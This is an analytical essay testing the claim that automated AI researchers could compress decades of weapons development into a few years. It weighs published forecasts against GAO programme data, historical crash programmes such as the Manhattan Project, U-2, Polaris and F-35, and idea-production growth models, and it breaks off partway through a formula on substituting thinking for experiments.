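# Could automated research compress decades of weapons development into a few years?

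## What exactly is being claimed?

Weapons development turns an idea for a weapon into a design that a factory can build and soldiers can rely on. Engineers do research, draw up a design, build prototypes, test them, change the design and test again. Finally, they have to show that the weapon works under the conditions in which a military will use it. This process takes years for a complex weapon.

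Since 2024, several writers on AI and national security have predicted that AI could greatly shorten weapons development. They start from the idea of an automated researcher, an AI system that can do the thinking work of a human scientist or engineer without step-by-step direction. Because software is easy to copy, one automated researcher could soon become millions. If those millions then worked on improving AI, the result might be superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Today's systems do part of a researcher's job. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic, an AI company, as reporting that by August 2026 AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision.

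### The claim in its authors' words

The best-known version of this claim comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He imagines billions of automated scientists, engineers and technicians, each much smarter than the smartest human, inventing day and night. If they worked on weapons, he writes, they would bring "the military technological advances of a century compressed to less than a decade". At that speed, he suggests, twentieth-century armies would have gone from horses, rifles and trenches to modern tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters, nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles a couple of years later, and to stealth and precision weapons a couple of years after that.

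Aschenbrenner also words the claim more modestly in the same essay, writing that militaries would quickly go through "decades of military technological progress". He thinks decades would be enough for a decisive advantage. He points to the Gulf War of 1991, when a US-led coalition destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war, and he credits a technological lead of 20 to 30 years: guided munitions, early stealth, better sensors and tank sights. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive.

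Aschenbrenner does briefly concede that nobody knows the limits of science and that many frictions could slow things down, but he immediately adds that a decisive advantage needs no godlike advances. He discusses one of these frictions further in an earlier essay in the series, *From AGI to Superintelligence*. He accepts that testing in the physical world is slower than testing in simulation, and that working out robotics and building the first robots would take time, but he puts the delay at a few years at most.

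In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse make the broader claim that AI will more likely than not deliver a century of technological progress within a decade. At that tenfold pace, about 200 days would have separated the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. They also expect new weapons, including engineered pathogens and swarms of insect-sized drones.

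MacAskill and Moorhouse, though, are forecasting a century of progress across the whole economy. The growth model behind their claim measures technology by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, and takes 1.25% a year as its normal growth. A hundred years at that rate would multiply productivity by about three and a half. They say the world could see that much progress even if medicine and high-energy particle physics stood still, provided that mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation moved fast enough. They also expect less acceleration wherever experiments are slow or expensive. Their forecast could therefore come true even if missile development sped up only a little, so it doesn't support Aschenbrenner's without a separate argument that weapons are among the fast fields.

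A third statement is even broader and vaguer. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, call superintelligence "a way to fast-track all future military innovation". They suggest it might produce, for example, sensors that reveal the position of nuclear submarines, or a missile defence good enough to stop an enemy from striking back. They don't estimate how much it would speed up weapons development. The tenfold speed-up in their paper, a decade of progress in a year, refers to AI research.

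By 2026 the idea had reached academic work on international security. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast while arguing against racing China to superintelligence, and add the sceptics' reply that even the most brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. But they also allow that even AI superior to humans in general might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulatory compliance all take time.

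### Know-how, a qualified design, a fielded force

Some of this disagreement comes from uncertainty about which of three stages would be reached early. A state can *know how to build* a weapon, meaning that its scientists understand the principle and have calculations and drawings that ought to work. It can have a *qualified design*, meaning that engineers have built, tested and corrected the weapon, and formally shown that it meets its requirements under the conditions of use. Or it can have a *fielded force*, with weapons delivered in numbers, trained crews and spare parts in depots.

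Aschenbrenner's examples are mostly of fielded forces. Tank armies and fighter armadas have to be manufactured, and the coalition won the Gulf War with equipment it already had. But he treats mass production as a further development, in which robot factories multiply and add quantity to the technological edge. Without the factories, his claim is about designs. The sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues emphasise procurement and production, so they seem to have fielded forces in mind. Both could be right, because the designs might come very early and the armies much later.

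Weapons development ends when a design is qualified, so the question is whether AI could compress the time it takes to get a qualified design. Know-how alone isn't enough, because a design that should work on paper often doesn't. A fielded force also requires factories, budgets and training, which take time however early the design arrives. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) makes a related distinction between two clocks, one for the pace of defence developments and one for the progress of science and technology. AI could make the science clock run much faster while barely changing the speed of the defence clock.

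### Putting a number on it

A single ratio makes the different wordings comparable:

compression factor = time at the usual pace ÷ time with AI

A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speedup. "Decades in a few years" implies about the same rate over a shorter period, since 30 years in three and 20 years in two are also factors of ten. Aschenbrenner's own illustrations vary around this value. In one, three steps of a couple of years each cover the changes between the trenches of 1914 and the Gulf War of 1991, which is 77 years of development in about six, or a factor of roughly 13. In another, a head start of one to three years yields 20 to 30 years of technology, which would require a factor of between about seven and 30. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress in general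 would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks.

Compressing development by a factor of ten is demanding. A weapon that normally takes twelve years to develop would have to be ready in a little over fourteen months, including prototypes, test campaigns and final demonstrations. If some share *s* of the usual time cannot shrink, the compression factor cannot exceed 1/*s*, even if everything else takes no time. The limit is two if half the time is fixed and four if a quarter is fixed. A factor of ten is possible only if a tenth or less is fixed. Small delays can also lower the factor substantially. Adding three years to Aschenbrenner's decade, which is about what he allows for robots and physical testing, lowers it from ten to below eight.

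Designers could avoid having to shorten every programme tenfold by skipping generations. A country that went straight from propeller fighters to stealth jets in an eight-year programme would gain decades without running any programme at ten times the normal speed. But much of what engineers learn from each generation comes from testing and from failures in service, so the leap works only if they can get that knowledge elsewhere or do the extra testing within the one long programme.

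The usual pace also needs to be defined carefully, because peacetime programmes spend time waiting for budgets and approvals. A frightened government could cut much of that waiting without any AI. That would shorten development, but it wouldn't be evidence of what automated researchers can do.

### A loaf of bread

The other ideas the argument needs are familiar from any project that involves waiting. For example, a baker wants to sell a new packaged loaf to a supermarket (the numbers are invented). In each round she spends two days studying the last loaf and adjusting the recipe, then one day letting the dough rise, baking it and letting it cool. This is her test cycle. After ten rounds, or 30 days, the loaf is right. The supermarket also wants proof that the wrapped loaf stays fresh for ten days, so she leaves some on a shelf for that long, which brings the whole project to 40 days.

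Her rounds are serial steps, because she can't choose the next recipe until she has tasted the last one. Designing the label is a parallel step, because she can do it while the dough rises. Finishing it early would not bring the loaf to the shop any sooner. The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, here the ten rounds and then the shelf test.

If an automated researcher does the baker's thinking in minutes, each round takes one day instead of three, and the project takes 20 days instead of 40. The compression factor is two, even though the thinking is hundreds of times faster.

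More ovens would help. With ten, the bakery can try ten recipes a day, so its experimental throughput, the number of tests it can complete in a given time, rises tenfold, although each test takes as long as before. Comparing ten loaves side by side might reduce the number of rounds needed from ten to three. The project would then take three days of baking and ten of waiting, and the factor would rise to about three.

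| | Rounds of baking | Shelf test | Total | Compression factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker alone | 30 days | 10 days | 40 days | 1 |
| Thinking takes minutes | 10 days | 10 days | 20 days | 2 |
| Ten ovens as well | 3 days | 10 days | 13 days | about 3 |

A tenfold speedup would leave four days, but the shelf test alone takes ten. That test is the loaf's qualification, the formal demonstration that it meets its requirements under the conditions of use. To shorten it, the bakery could keep loaves in a warm, damp cabinet where bread spoils faster, or calculate the shelf life from the recipe. A sensible supermarket would ask for evidence that either method predicts what happens in a shop, and the bakery would have to compare the predictions with real loaves on shop shelves. For a simulation, this comparison is called validation.

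It makes some difference whether the AI researchers are many or fast. Aschenbrenner estimates that a company could run fewer copies, about one million, and raise their speed from around five times to around a hundred times that of a human. Faster copies would shorten the time spent on study, and more copies would find better candidates for the limited number of tests that can run at once, but neither would shorten the physical tests themselves.

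If the baker had needed a month of study per round, the automated researcher would have made a huge difference. A cyberweapon may be a case like that, because it is software that its makers can test on computers, but a new rocket motor probably isn't. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar argument in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He expected the effect of better-than-human intelligence to vary by task and field, and rejected both the view that real-world data and social factors would leave it with little to add and the opposite extreme.

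### What would have to be true

MacAskill and Moorhouse can let fast fields make up for slow ones, because their century is an average over the economy. A single weapon allows no such averaging. Brilliant guidance software does not make up for a rocket motor that is still on the test stand. For a compression factor of about ten on qualified designs, all of the following therefore have to hold together:

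- Automated researchers can do practically all the thinking in weapons development, including the planning of tests and the diagnosis of failures. Whatever stays with humans stays at human speed. Chan and colleagues list hard-to-automate tasks among the frictions that could slow even AI research, which people do almost entirely on computers.
- Extra thinking keeps paying off. Chan and colleagues note that many scientific fields have needed more and more research labour to sustain the same rate of progress, and that additional researchers may duplicate one another's work.
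- Simulation can take the place of most physical tests, and somebody has validated it for the weapon in question, including weapons unlike any that exist.
- Laboratories, test ranges, crews and special materials are plentiful enough for the experiments that remain. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect strong incentives to build more of them, first with human labour under AI direction and later with robots.
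- The serial steps that nobody can shorten add up to no more than about a tenth of the usual development time.
- Qualification shrinks along with everything else, for new materials as well as for finished weapons, and the officials who sign off on a weapon accept the quicker evidence.
- All this applies to a broad range of weapons. The example that Chan and colleagues give of a modest lead becoming decisive is cyberspace, and a century of military technology also contains jet engines, warheads and submarines.

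## How long do weapons take to develop, and what takes the time?

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, reviews the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programmes every year. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) puts the average time from the start of a major programme to a first usable capability at just over 12 years, up from the year before. This average combines results with forecasts. On average, the 43 programmes that have reached the milestone took 132 months (11 years), while 17 that haven't are expected to take 149 months.

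The milestone, initial operational capability, usually means that some units have the weapon in its minimum useful form and can operate and maintain it. That comes somewhat later than a qualified design, because the units also need deliveries and training. But GAO counts only from a programme's formal start, which leaves out earlier research and arguments about what to buy. The two differences partly cancel out, so eleven years is a reasonable baseline for large American weapons.

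GAO's average is, if anything, too low, because it leaves out six programmes that have yet to set a new delivery date, most of them after long delays. Cancelled programmes never reach that milestone. The Army recently cancelled a light tank, the M-10 Booker, after more than seven years of development, and the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling the new control system for GPS satellites after 13 years and more than $7 billion.

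GAO mostly blames the Pentagon's practice of fixing requirements, cost and schedule before design begins and then working through the stages in order, which can leave a weapon obsolete by the time it arrives. Programme offices attribute their delays to immature technology, faulty software and poor test results, among other things. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* for 2025 gives the reasons for six delays of about a year or more. One programme had unresolved design problems, and another had an unreliable key technology. The other four were waiting for ships to test on, for another ship's test schedule, for money to buy enough aircraft, or for slow procurement and modification work. Automated researchers could help with design problems but not with the availability of ships.

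The Pentagon has tried a faster route, meant to deliver a prototype or a fielded weapon within five years, with mixed results. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes that took this route started with immature technologies, and GAO found that several could not deliver anything usable in time. The F-15EX fighter reached full-rate production within five years, but it is an upgrade of an aircraft that American industry was already building for foreign customers. GAO rates maturity on a nine-level scale, on which level 7 roughly means that a prototype works in realistic conditions. Moving up one level can take several years, and it gets harder towards the top. So some of the eleven years remains even when the government cuts procedure.

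### Where the F-35's years went

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds in three versions. The Air Force's version uses ordinary runways, the Marine Corps' can land vertically, and the Navy's flies from aircraft carriers. Most of the dates below come from *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program* (2022), a history by the Congressional Research Service, which does research for Congress. The final approval date comes from the same agency's *F-35 Lightning II* (2024).

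| Phase | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Early requirements, funding and concepts | late 1993 to November 1996 | about 3 years |
| Competing demonstrators and choice of a winner | November 1996 to October 2001 | about 5 years |
| Detailed design, up to the main design review | October 2001 to February 2006 | 4 years 4 months |
| From the review to the first flight | February to December 2006 | 10 months |
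| Test flights, repair of faults, software, other two versions | December 2006 to April 2018 | 11 years 4 months |
| Operational testing and approval of full-rate production | April 2018 to March 2024 | 5 years 11 months |

The phases overlap more than the table shows. The Pentagon didn't issue the joint requirements until March 2000, in the middle of the demonstrator phase, and the Navy's version had its design review in June 2007, after the Air Force's version had flown. The Marines declared their first squadron ready in July 2015, almost three years before development testing ended. Testing also can't be separated from repair, because the same aircraft went back and forth between the two.

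The F-35 programme took sixteen and a half years from the contract to the end of development testing, and more than two-thirds of that came after the first flight. Little of that time was spent flying. The test teams flew about 17,000 hours in more than 9,200 sorties, which is less than two years of continuous flight by one aircraft. The rest of the time went into building and preparing test aircraft, analysing results, correcting faults and waiting for software. NAVAIR's *F-35 completes most comprehensive flight test program in aviation history* reports that on the last development flight, engineers were still measuring the loads on the Navy version's structure as it carried 2,000-pound bombs and Sidewinder missiles.

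The costliest single problem on record was excess weight. The Marine version of the F-35 was 3,000 pounds too heavy, a serious fault in an aircraft that has to hover, and a 2016 Pentagon briefing estimated that the problem caused a three-year delay and $6.5 billion in added costs. An institutional decision made this technical problem worse. Developers would normally start with the simplest version and apply the lessons to the harder ones, but the Marines needed to replace their aging Harriers first, so the program began with the most difficult version, and its problems delayed the other two.

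Budget decisions and optimistic planning also contributed to the delay. In November 2009 a Pentagon team estimated that development needed another 30 months. The acquisition chief, Ashton Carter, extended it by 13 months and proposed to make up the difference by adding aircraft to the test fleet. In its 2013 budget the Pentagon postponed purchases of 179 aircraft to save money, which contributed to the overall delay. When GAO reviewed the programme in 2009, the Pentagon planned to finish the test flights in 2014, largely by replacing many of them with other methods. GAO objected that nobody had yet shown that so many flights could be replaced. By April 2011 the end date was 2018, which GAO counted as a five-year delay.

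Without that five-year slip, the F-35's development would still have taken about twelve years. The slip made up 30% of the sixteen and a half years, which is a reasonable first guess at how much development time better planning could have saved, although the weight problem shows that some of the overrun was spent on real engineering.

Approval added almost six more years. The F-35 had 873 known deficiencies when it entered operational testing, in which independent testers try a weapon as its users would. The testers needed a special simulator because no test range could reproduce a modern air defence at realistic density. By late 2020 the simulator was more than three years late, and 64 of the remaining trials had to wait for it. The simulator was itself difficult to engineer, so this delay doesn't fit neatly under either bureaucracy or physics.

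### Three programmes in a hurry

The US Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August 1942 to build an atomic bomb. Thirty-five months later, on 16 July 1945, it exploded one in the New Mexico desert. The project cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars and employed roughly 130,000 people at its peak, most of whom built and ran factories. Vincent Jones's *Manhattan* (1985) is the Army's official history of the project.

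Nobody knew which way of making the bomb material would work, so General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, paid for several at once. Plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium by three different methods, and reactors at Hanford in Washington State made plutonium. Contractors began building one enrichment plant before anyone had a workable version of the filter it depended on. A normal programme would have waited for results from the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge before building at Hanford, but work there was already under way when the pilot started up in November 1943. The project also used a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without first exploding one in a test, a step that would now seem essential.

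Even so, the scientists had to wait for some things. They had planned a simple gun-type plutonium bomb, in which one piece of plutonium is fired into another, but gave it up in July 1944 because plutonium from a reactor releases too many stray neutrons. They could measure this only after the Oak Ridge reactor had made some plutonium. When the first large reactor started at Hanford that September, its power soon died away because xenon, a fission product, absorbed neutrons. The engineers recovered fairly quickly, but only because the contractor, DuPont, had left room for extra fuel as a precaution. The reactors then had to run until the following summer to make enough plutonium for a test.

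The U-2 is a spy plane rather than a weapon, but it posed similar engineering problems. President Eisenhower approved it in November 1954, Lockheed flew the first one in August 1955, and the CIA sent one over Eastern Europe on 20 June 1956, about 19 months after the approval. The CIA's official history, by Gregory Pedlow and Donald Welzenbach, describes an organisation that was very small by the standards of the F-35. Kelly Johnson's design team at Lockheed numbered in the dozens, and the contract for the first 20 airframes was worth about $22.5 million.

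To save time on the U-2, Johnson originally proposed using the fuselage of a fighter that Lockheed had already designed, and the engine was a version of one already in production. His engineers worked beside the shop floor, so mechanics could start on parts before the full set of drawings was ready. He also ignored the military's usual strength requirements, and the early aircraft had no ejection seat. He could not hurry a fix for the engines in the same way. They kept going out in the thin air at high altitude, and the problem eased only when a better version arrived. Three pilots died in U-2 crashes in 1956.

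Polaris was a nuclear missile that submarines could launch from under water. The Navy set up an office for sea-based ballistic missiles in November 1955, at first to adapt a large liquid-fuelled Army missile, and got permission for a smaller solid-fuelled one in December 1956. Thousands of firms contributed, and the submarine *George Washington* left on the first armed patrol on 15 November 1960, 47 months after the Navy got that permission.

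After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the Navy moved the target date from 1963 to 1960 and accepted a shorter range for the first missiles. It developed the missile, guidance, warhead and submarine at the same time. Planners had committed to a warhead lighter than any that existed because weapon designers promised that one would be ready. To get a submarine quickly, the shipyard cut open an attack submarine it was already building and inserted a section for the missiles. Flight testing took longer than hoped. The first launch of the test series failed in September 1958, and a clear success came only in April 1959, after several more failures and repairs. A submarine was on patrol in 1960, but because of the haste, part of its weapon was arguably not yet a qualified design. Weapon scientists later discovered that a safety device could have stopped many of the warheads from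 exploding.

| | Start | First test or use | Total | Part spent building plants or testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | August 1942 | July 1945 | 35 months | about 28 months from the start of work at Hanford |
| U-2 | November 1954 | June 1956 | 19 months | about 10 months from the first flight |
| Polaris | December 1956 | November 1960 | 47 months | about 26 months from the first test launch |

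### How much of the delay could a government remove?

The three programmes took 34 months on average, about a quarter of GAO's 132 months. At face value, this means a frightened enough government could cut three-quarters of today's development time without AI. GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026) also says that American weapons buying has wasted decades as well as billions of dollars since 1990, so GAO clearly thinks much of the delay is avoidable.

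The last column of the table matters more for AI. Suppose a government had removed all the waiting and automated researchers had done all the designing instantly, while building and testing took as long as they did in these programmes. Compared with 132 months, the compression factor would be about five for the bomb and Polaris. It would be about 13 for the U-2, but that figure is too high because it leaves out the months Lockheed spent building the first aircraft. These factors aren't strict limits, because the testing periods include time engineers spent working out why something had failed, which automated researchers could shorten. Even so, a tenfold speedup would require building and testing to go faster than in almost any famous crash programme.

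Running testing and production in parallel got the F-35 to squadrons earlier but didn't bring the end of testing any closer. In 2009 GAO warned that the Pentagon might order 360 aircraft, for about $57 billion, before development flight testing was over. Lockheed Martin had built more than 990 by the time the Pentagon approved full-rate production in 2024. Because of the overlap, every fault discovered late was also present in aircraft the services already owned.

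Groves could accept the risk of overlap because he was funding several approaches to the same problem and needed only one to work. The Pentagon was mostly buying many copies of a single design. The Air Force is now taking a similar risk with a hypersonic cruise missile. DefenseScoop reports that programme officials told GAO they are testing parts while still completing the design, and may have to redesign key parts if those fail.

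### Lucky programmes and simpler weapons

But the fast programmes are a selected sample. People remember the Manhattan Project, the U-2 and Polaris because they worked. The United States also spent about 15 years and roughly $1 billion on a nuclear-powered aircraft, with equally capable scientists and a military that badly wanted it, but cancelled it in 1961 before any aircraft had flown on nuclear power. The average for all the period's urgent programmes would be much longer than 34 months, and some never finished.

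The slow sample is also unrepresentative. GAO's figures cover only the most expensive programmes, which are likely to be the most complicated. Many smaller weapons take less time to develop. The selection of both samples therefore exaggerates the gap, and there's no clean way to correct for it.

Management also explains less of the difference in development times than people often assume. The planning charts the Navy used on the Polaris missile became famous, and other agencies copied them. Harvey Sapolsky, in *The Polaris System Development* (1972), argued that the charts did little to speed up the engineering and were useful mainly for keeping outside critics away. It helped more that the office had a clear goal, plenty of money and enough political skill to be left alone. A government can't always create those conditions, even in an emergency.

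Complexity is a harder objection to answer. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that weapons have become so complex that rivals can no longer copy them easily. A modern fighter has far more components than an early one, the components must work together within much tighter tolerances, and software now controls many of the aircraft's functions. Each added component can interfere with many others, so the number of possible problems grows faster than the number of parts. Gilli and Gilli compare imperial Germany, which caught up with British battleships fairly quickly before 1914, with China, which has had much more trouble matching American stealth fighters despite extensive spying.

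Gilli and Gilli were writing about imitation, but their reasoning also applies to development times. If more interactions can go wrong, engineers need more rounds of testing to find the ones that do. The U-2's flight testing took under a year, while the F-35's took longer than GAO's average for a whole programme, from start to first use.

It isn't clear how much this complexity would slow down millions of automated researchers. AI might be very good at keeping track of a huge number of interfaces and at writing and checking millions of lines of code. If complexity is mainly a burden on human attention, AI could remove much of that burden. But Gilli and Gilli also stress that the knowledge needed to build a modern fighter is largely tacit, meaning that teams and factories have it from experience and it isn't written down. China stole many documents and still had to learn by building and testing.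 Automated researchers would also start with the documents and would have to learn the rest from prototypes.

At least one programme from a more complex era was fast. Lockheed received the contract for the F-117, the first operational stealth aircraft, in November 1978. The F-117 first flew in June 1981, and the Air Force had a combat-ready unit in October 1983, 59 months after the contract. The shape was radically new, but Lockheed took the engines from one existing fighter and much of the flight control system from another. The U-2, the Polaris submarine and the F-15EX also depended on existing parts. The Manhattan Project is the only case here in which almost everything important was new, and it needed a far larger industrial effort.

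These corrections allow a rough estimate. The F-35's five-year slip suggests that about 30% of the usual time is avoidable. The F-117 took 55% less time than GAO's average, and Polaris 64% less. So perhaps a third to two-thirds of the eleven years is institutional delay that a determined government could remove without AI, leaving about four to eight years. That remaining time includes a lot of thinking by human engineers as well as physical work. But a tenfold speedup would mean finishing in 13 months, so even after the best reforms, automated researchers would have to make development another three and a half to seven times faster.

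### Could the twentieth century have happened in a decade?

This section has so far covered single programmes, but Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* describes a whole series of them, from trench warfare to stealth aircraft, in about six years. Compressing a series adds a difficulty, because some weapons depend on tools from an earlier generation of technology.

When the US Army Air Forces wanted to copy the British engineer Frank Whittle's jet engine in 1941, they chose General Electric because it had spent years building turbosuperchargers. By the 1930s, engineers wanted piston aircraft to fly higher, where the air is too thin for an ordinary engine. One solution was the turbosupercharger, in which a small turbine runs on the engine's hot exhaust and drives a compressor that pushes more air into the cylinders. A jet engine also needs a compressor and a turbine that can survive very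 hot gas, and General Electric already knew which metals would hold together in that heat and how to make blades out of them.

With stronger government support, Whittle could probably have developed his jet engine several years sooner. He applied for a patent in 1930, but the Air Ministry showed little interest, and he let the patent lapse in 1935 because he couldn't afford the renewal fee. His first engine ran in 1937, and one of his engines powered an aircraft in 1941. Support couldn't have eliminated all of the delay, because he also had to get fuel to burn steadily in a fast stream of air and find turbine blades that didn't fail. He learned how to do both mainly by running engines until something broke.

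Electronics developed alongside the jet. In 1940, British physicists built the cavity magnetron, a device that made radar small and precise enough for a night fighter. Receivers for the magnetron's short wavelengths worked best with small crystals of silicon or germanium, so during the war laboratories learned to make both materials much purer. Bell Laboratories used germanium from this work to make the first transistor in December 1947. It's hard to see how anyone could have made a useful transistor in 1930, even with a perfect theory, because nobody could supply pure enough material.

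Guided missiles then drew on both lines of development. Jets flew so fast that pilots had little time to hit one another with guns, which gave the Navy a reason to want the Sidewinder, a missile that steers towards the heat of an engine and entered service in 1956. Its electronics had to survive a violent launch. American engineers had learned to make such electronics during the war, for shells with a tiny radio inside that set them off near an aircraft. The Johns Hopkins University laboratory that developed those shells went on to develop some of the Navy's first anti-aircraft missiles. Polaris also needed a guidance computer small enough to fit in the missile, which its designers built with transistors.

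Stealth aircraft depended on an even longer series of earlier advances. In the mid-1970s, Lockheed's engineers used a computer program to predict how radar waves would bounce off an aircraft. The program and the computers of the day could handle only flat surfaces, so the F-117 was built with flat panels. The B-2 bomber, which came a few years later, has smooth curves because its designers had better computers. Those computers used integrated circuits, and the makers of missile guidance systems were among the first large customers for integrated circuits in the 1960s.

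Not every generation of weapons was necessary. Germany flew the V-2 ballistic missile in 1942 without transistors, and the first Sidewinder missiles used vacuum tubes. A country that somehow had the factories of 1980 could have skipped propeller fighters. Skipping the industries that make a weapon's parts is much harder, because the advances that had to come in order were mostly in tools and materials, such as pure germanium, heat-resistant alloys or fast computers, and only sometimes in the weapons themselves.

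Suppose five generations of tools had to follow one another: radar with its purified crystals, the transistor, computers built from transistors, integrated circuits, and computers good enough to design a stealth aircraft. (One could reasonably count four or seven instead.) At the Manhattan Project's pace of 35 months per generation, all five would take almost 15 years. If automated researchers did the thinking instantly, each generation would still need 28 months for building and operating plants, and the total would be just under 12 years. These totals would compress the 77 years from 1914 to the Gulf War by a factor of about five to seven.

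That speedup is large enough to satisfy the weaker version of Aschenbrenner's claim, that decades of progress could happen within a decade or so, but it falls short of his six years. It also assumes something close to the Manhattan Project five times in a row, with no mistakes about which tool to build next. However, automated researchers would start from today's industry rather than that of 1914. Some of the tools they need for the next generation of weapons may already exist, which would shorten the chain.

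## How much would millions more researchers speed up research?

Economists estimate the effect of extra researchers with an idea production function, a formula that links the pace of technological progress to the amount of research going on. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses one to support its forecast of a century of progress in a decade. The formula allows for duplicated work, and for ideas getting harder to find once people have found the easy ones:

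growth rate of A = α × S^λ ÷ A^β

- *A* is the level of technology, measured here by total factor productivity.
- *S* is research effort, roughly the number of researchers.
- *α* (alpha) is a constant that sets the scale.
- *λ* (lambda) shows how well researchers work in parallel. At 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At lower values, some of the extra effort goes into duplicate work.
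- *β* (beta) shows how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

MacAskill and Moorhouse take λ = ¾ and β = 2.4 from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared research effort with the progress it produced. At these values, a hundred times as many researchers would make progress only about 30 times faster. Once technology is twice as advanced, it takes about nine times as many researchers to keep the same pace.

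Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort grew by an average of 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015, while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse round the 4.3% to 4%. Progress stays steady when the growing number of researchers offsets the growing difficulty of research, which happens when technology advances by ¾ × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25%, a year.

### Six hundred times the effort

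A century in a decade means raising that rate to 12.5% a year and keeping it there. Because of duplication, a tenfold jump in the pace of progress takes 10^(1/λ), or about 21.5, times as many researchers. From then on ideas also get harder to find ten times as fast, so the research force has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%. Over ten years this comes to:

21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 21.5 × 29 ≈ 620

This calculation assumes that the research workforce jumps on the first day. If it grows smoothly instead, MacAskill and Moorhouse find that it has to double every year, growing about a thousandfold over the decade.

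λ is hard to measure, but the answer isn't very sensitive to it. The total would be about 290 if researchers never duplicated anything, and about 2,900 if λ were only ½. MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite work suggesting that around half of the apparent duplication is actually due to less able people entering research as it expands, a problem that copies of one AI system wouldn't have.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that there are roughly ten million working human researchers. Adding three million automated researchers of ordinary ability would raise research effort by 30% and speed up progress by a little over a fifth. A 620-fold increase in research effort would take the equivalent of about six billion people. Weapons research employs only part of the ten million, so three million automated researchers would speed it up much more if they all worked on weapons.

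Billions of automated researchers are possible, though. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading AI company already has enough computing power to run the equivalent of two million to 200 million researchers, if AI systems with expert ability need about as much computing power as today's systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative projection assumes that training runs stop growing once AI matches human researchers, and that AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. Better algorithms still make each chip 2.5 times more productive every year, and the stock of chips for running AI doubles every year, so research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over a decade. (A later passage says ten billion, but their table and growth rate both give ten million.) By their calculation, this would produce more than 300 years of ordinary progress in ten years.

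### Too many researchers at once

Nobody has ever seen a ten-million-fold increase in research effort, and the formula may fail long before that point. It puts no upper limit on the speedup, so it implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in an afternoon.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell objects to this feature of the standard models. He imagines engineers trying to cut a factory's cost of making robots. However many engineers join the team, the factory won't be twice as productive ten minutes later, because somebody has to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. More researchers help only as long as somebody can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results. Better tools let more researchers work usefully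 at once, but inventing those tools also takes research and time.

Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably cause an explosion in technology. Automated researchers should be much easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share all their experimental records. He expects a large one-off gain from this easier coordination, and then progress that depends on how fast coordination keeps improving.

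MacAskill and Moorhouse tried a version of their model that includes this problem, an idea they credit to Trammell. In that version, each tenfold increase in researchers adds about 2.6 percentage points to the growth rate. A ten-million-fold increase then makes progress about 13 times faster than normal. This is barely above the tenfold target, and it leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. They admit that when they include that difficulty, the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear. Their large safety margin therefore comes from assuming that the ten-millionth researcher is still useful in much the same way as the tenth.

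### The allowance for experiments

All these calculations count only thinking, but research also needs laboratories, materials and tests. To allow for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase in research effort from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. The conservative projection is still a thousand times higher than that.

The calculation behind the factor of ten splits research effort into cognitive labour, *C*, and physical labour and equipment, *P*, and replaces *S* in the formula with C^0.7 × P^0.3. The 0.7 is the approximate share of American research spending that goes on labour. If *P* doesn't grow at all, cognitive labour has to jump about 80-fold at the start instead of 21.5-fold, then grow 57% a year instead of 40%. The total increase is about 7,400-fold, or 12 times the original 620, so a factor of ten is a fair summary of the result.

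The problem is the formula itself, which assumes that thinking can replace experiments at a generous rate, however few experiments are left. Under it, a programme that lost half its test flights could make up for them with 35% more thinking, and one that lost 99 out of every hundred would need only about seven times as much. An engineer might accept the first substitution, but hardly anyone who has worked on a new rocket motor would accept the second. The formula implies that more thinking could make up for losing even 999 flights in a thousand.

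### How easily can thinking replace experiments?

A more general formula makes this rate of exchange adjustable. Economists call the adjustable number the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). It tells how easily one input can replace another. More exactly, if one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to the other, users raise its quantity relative to the other by σ%. With thinking *T* and experiments *E* equally important, the formula is:

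output = (½ × T^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × E^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

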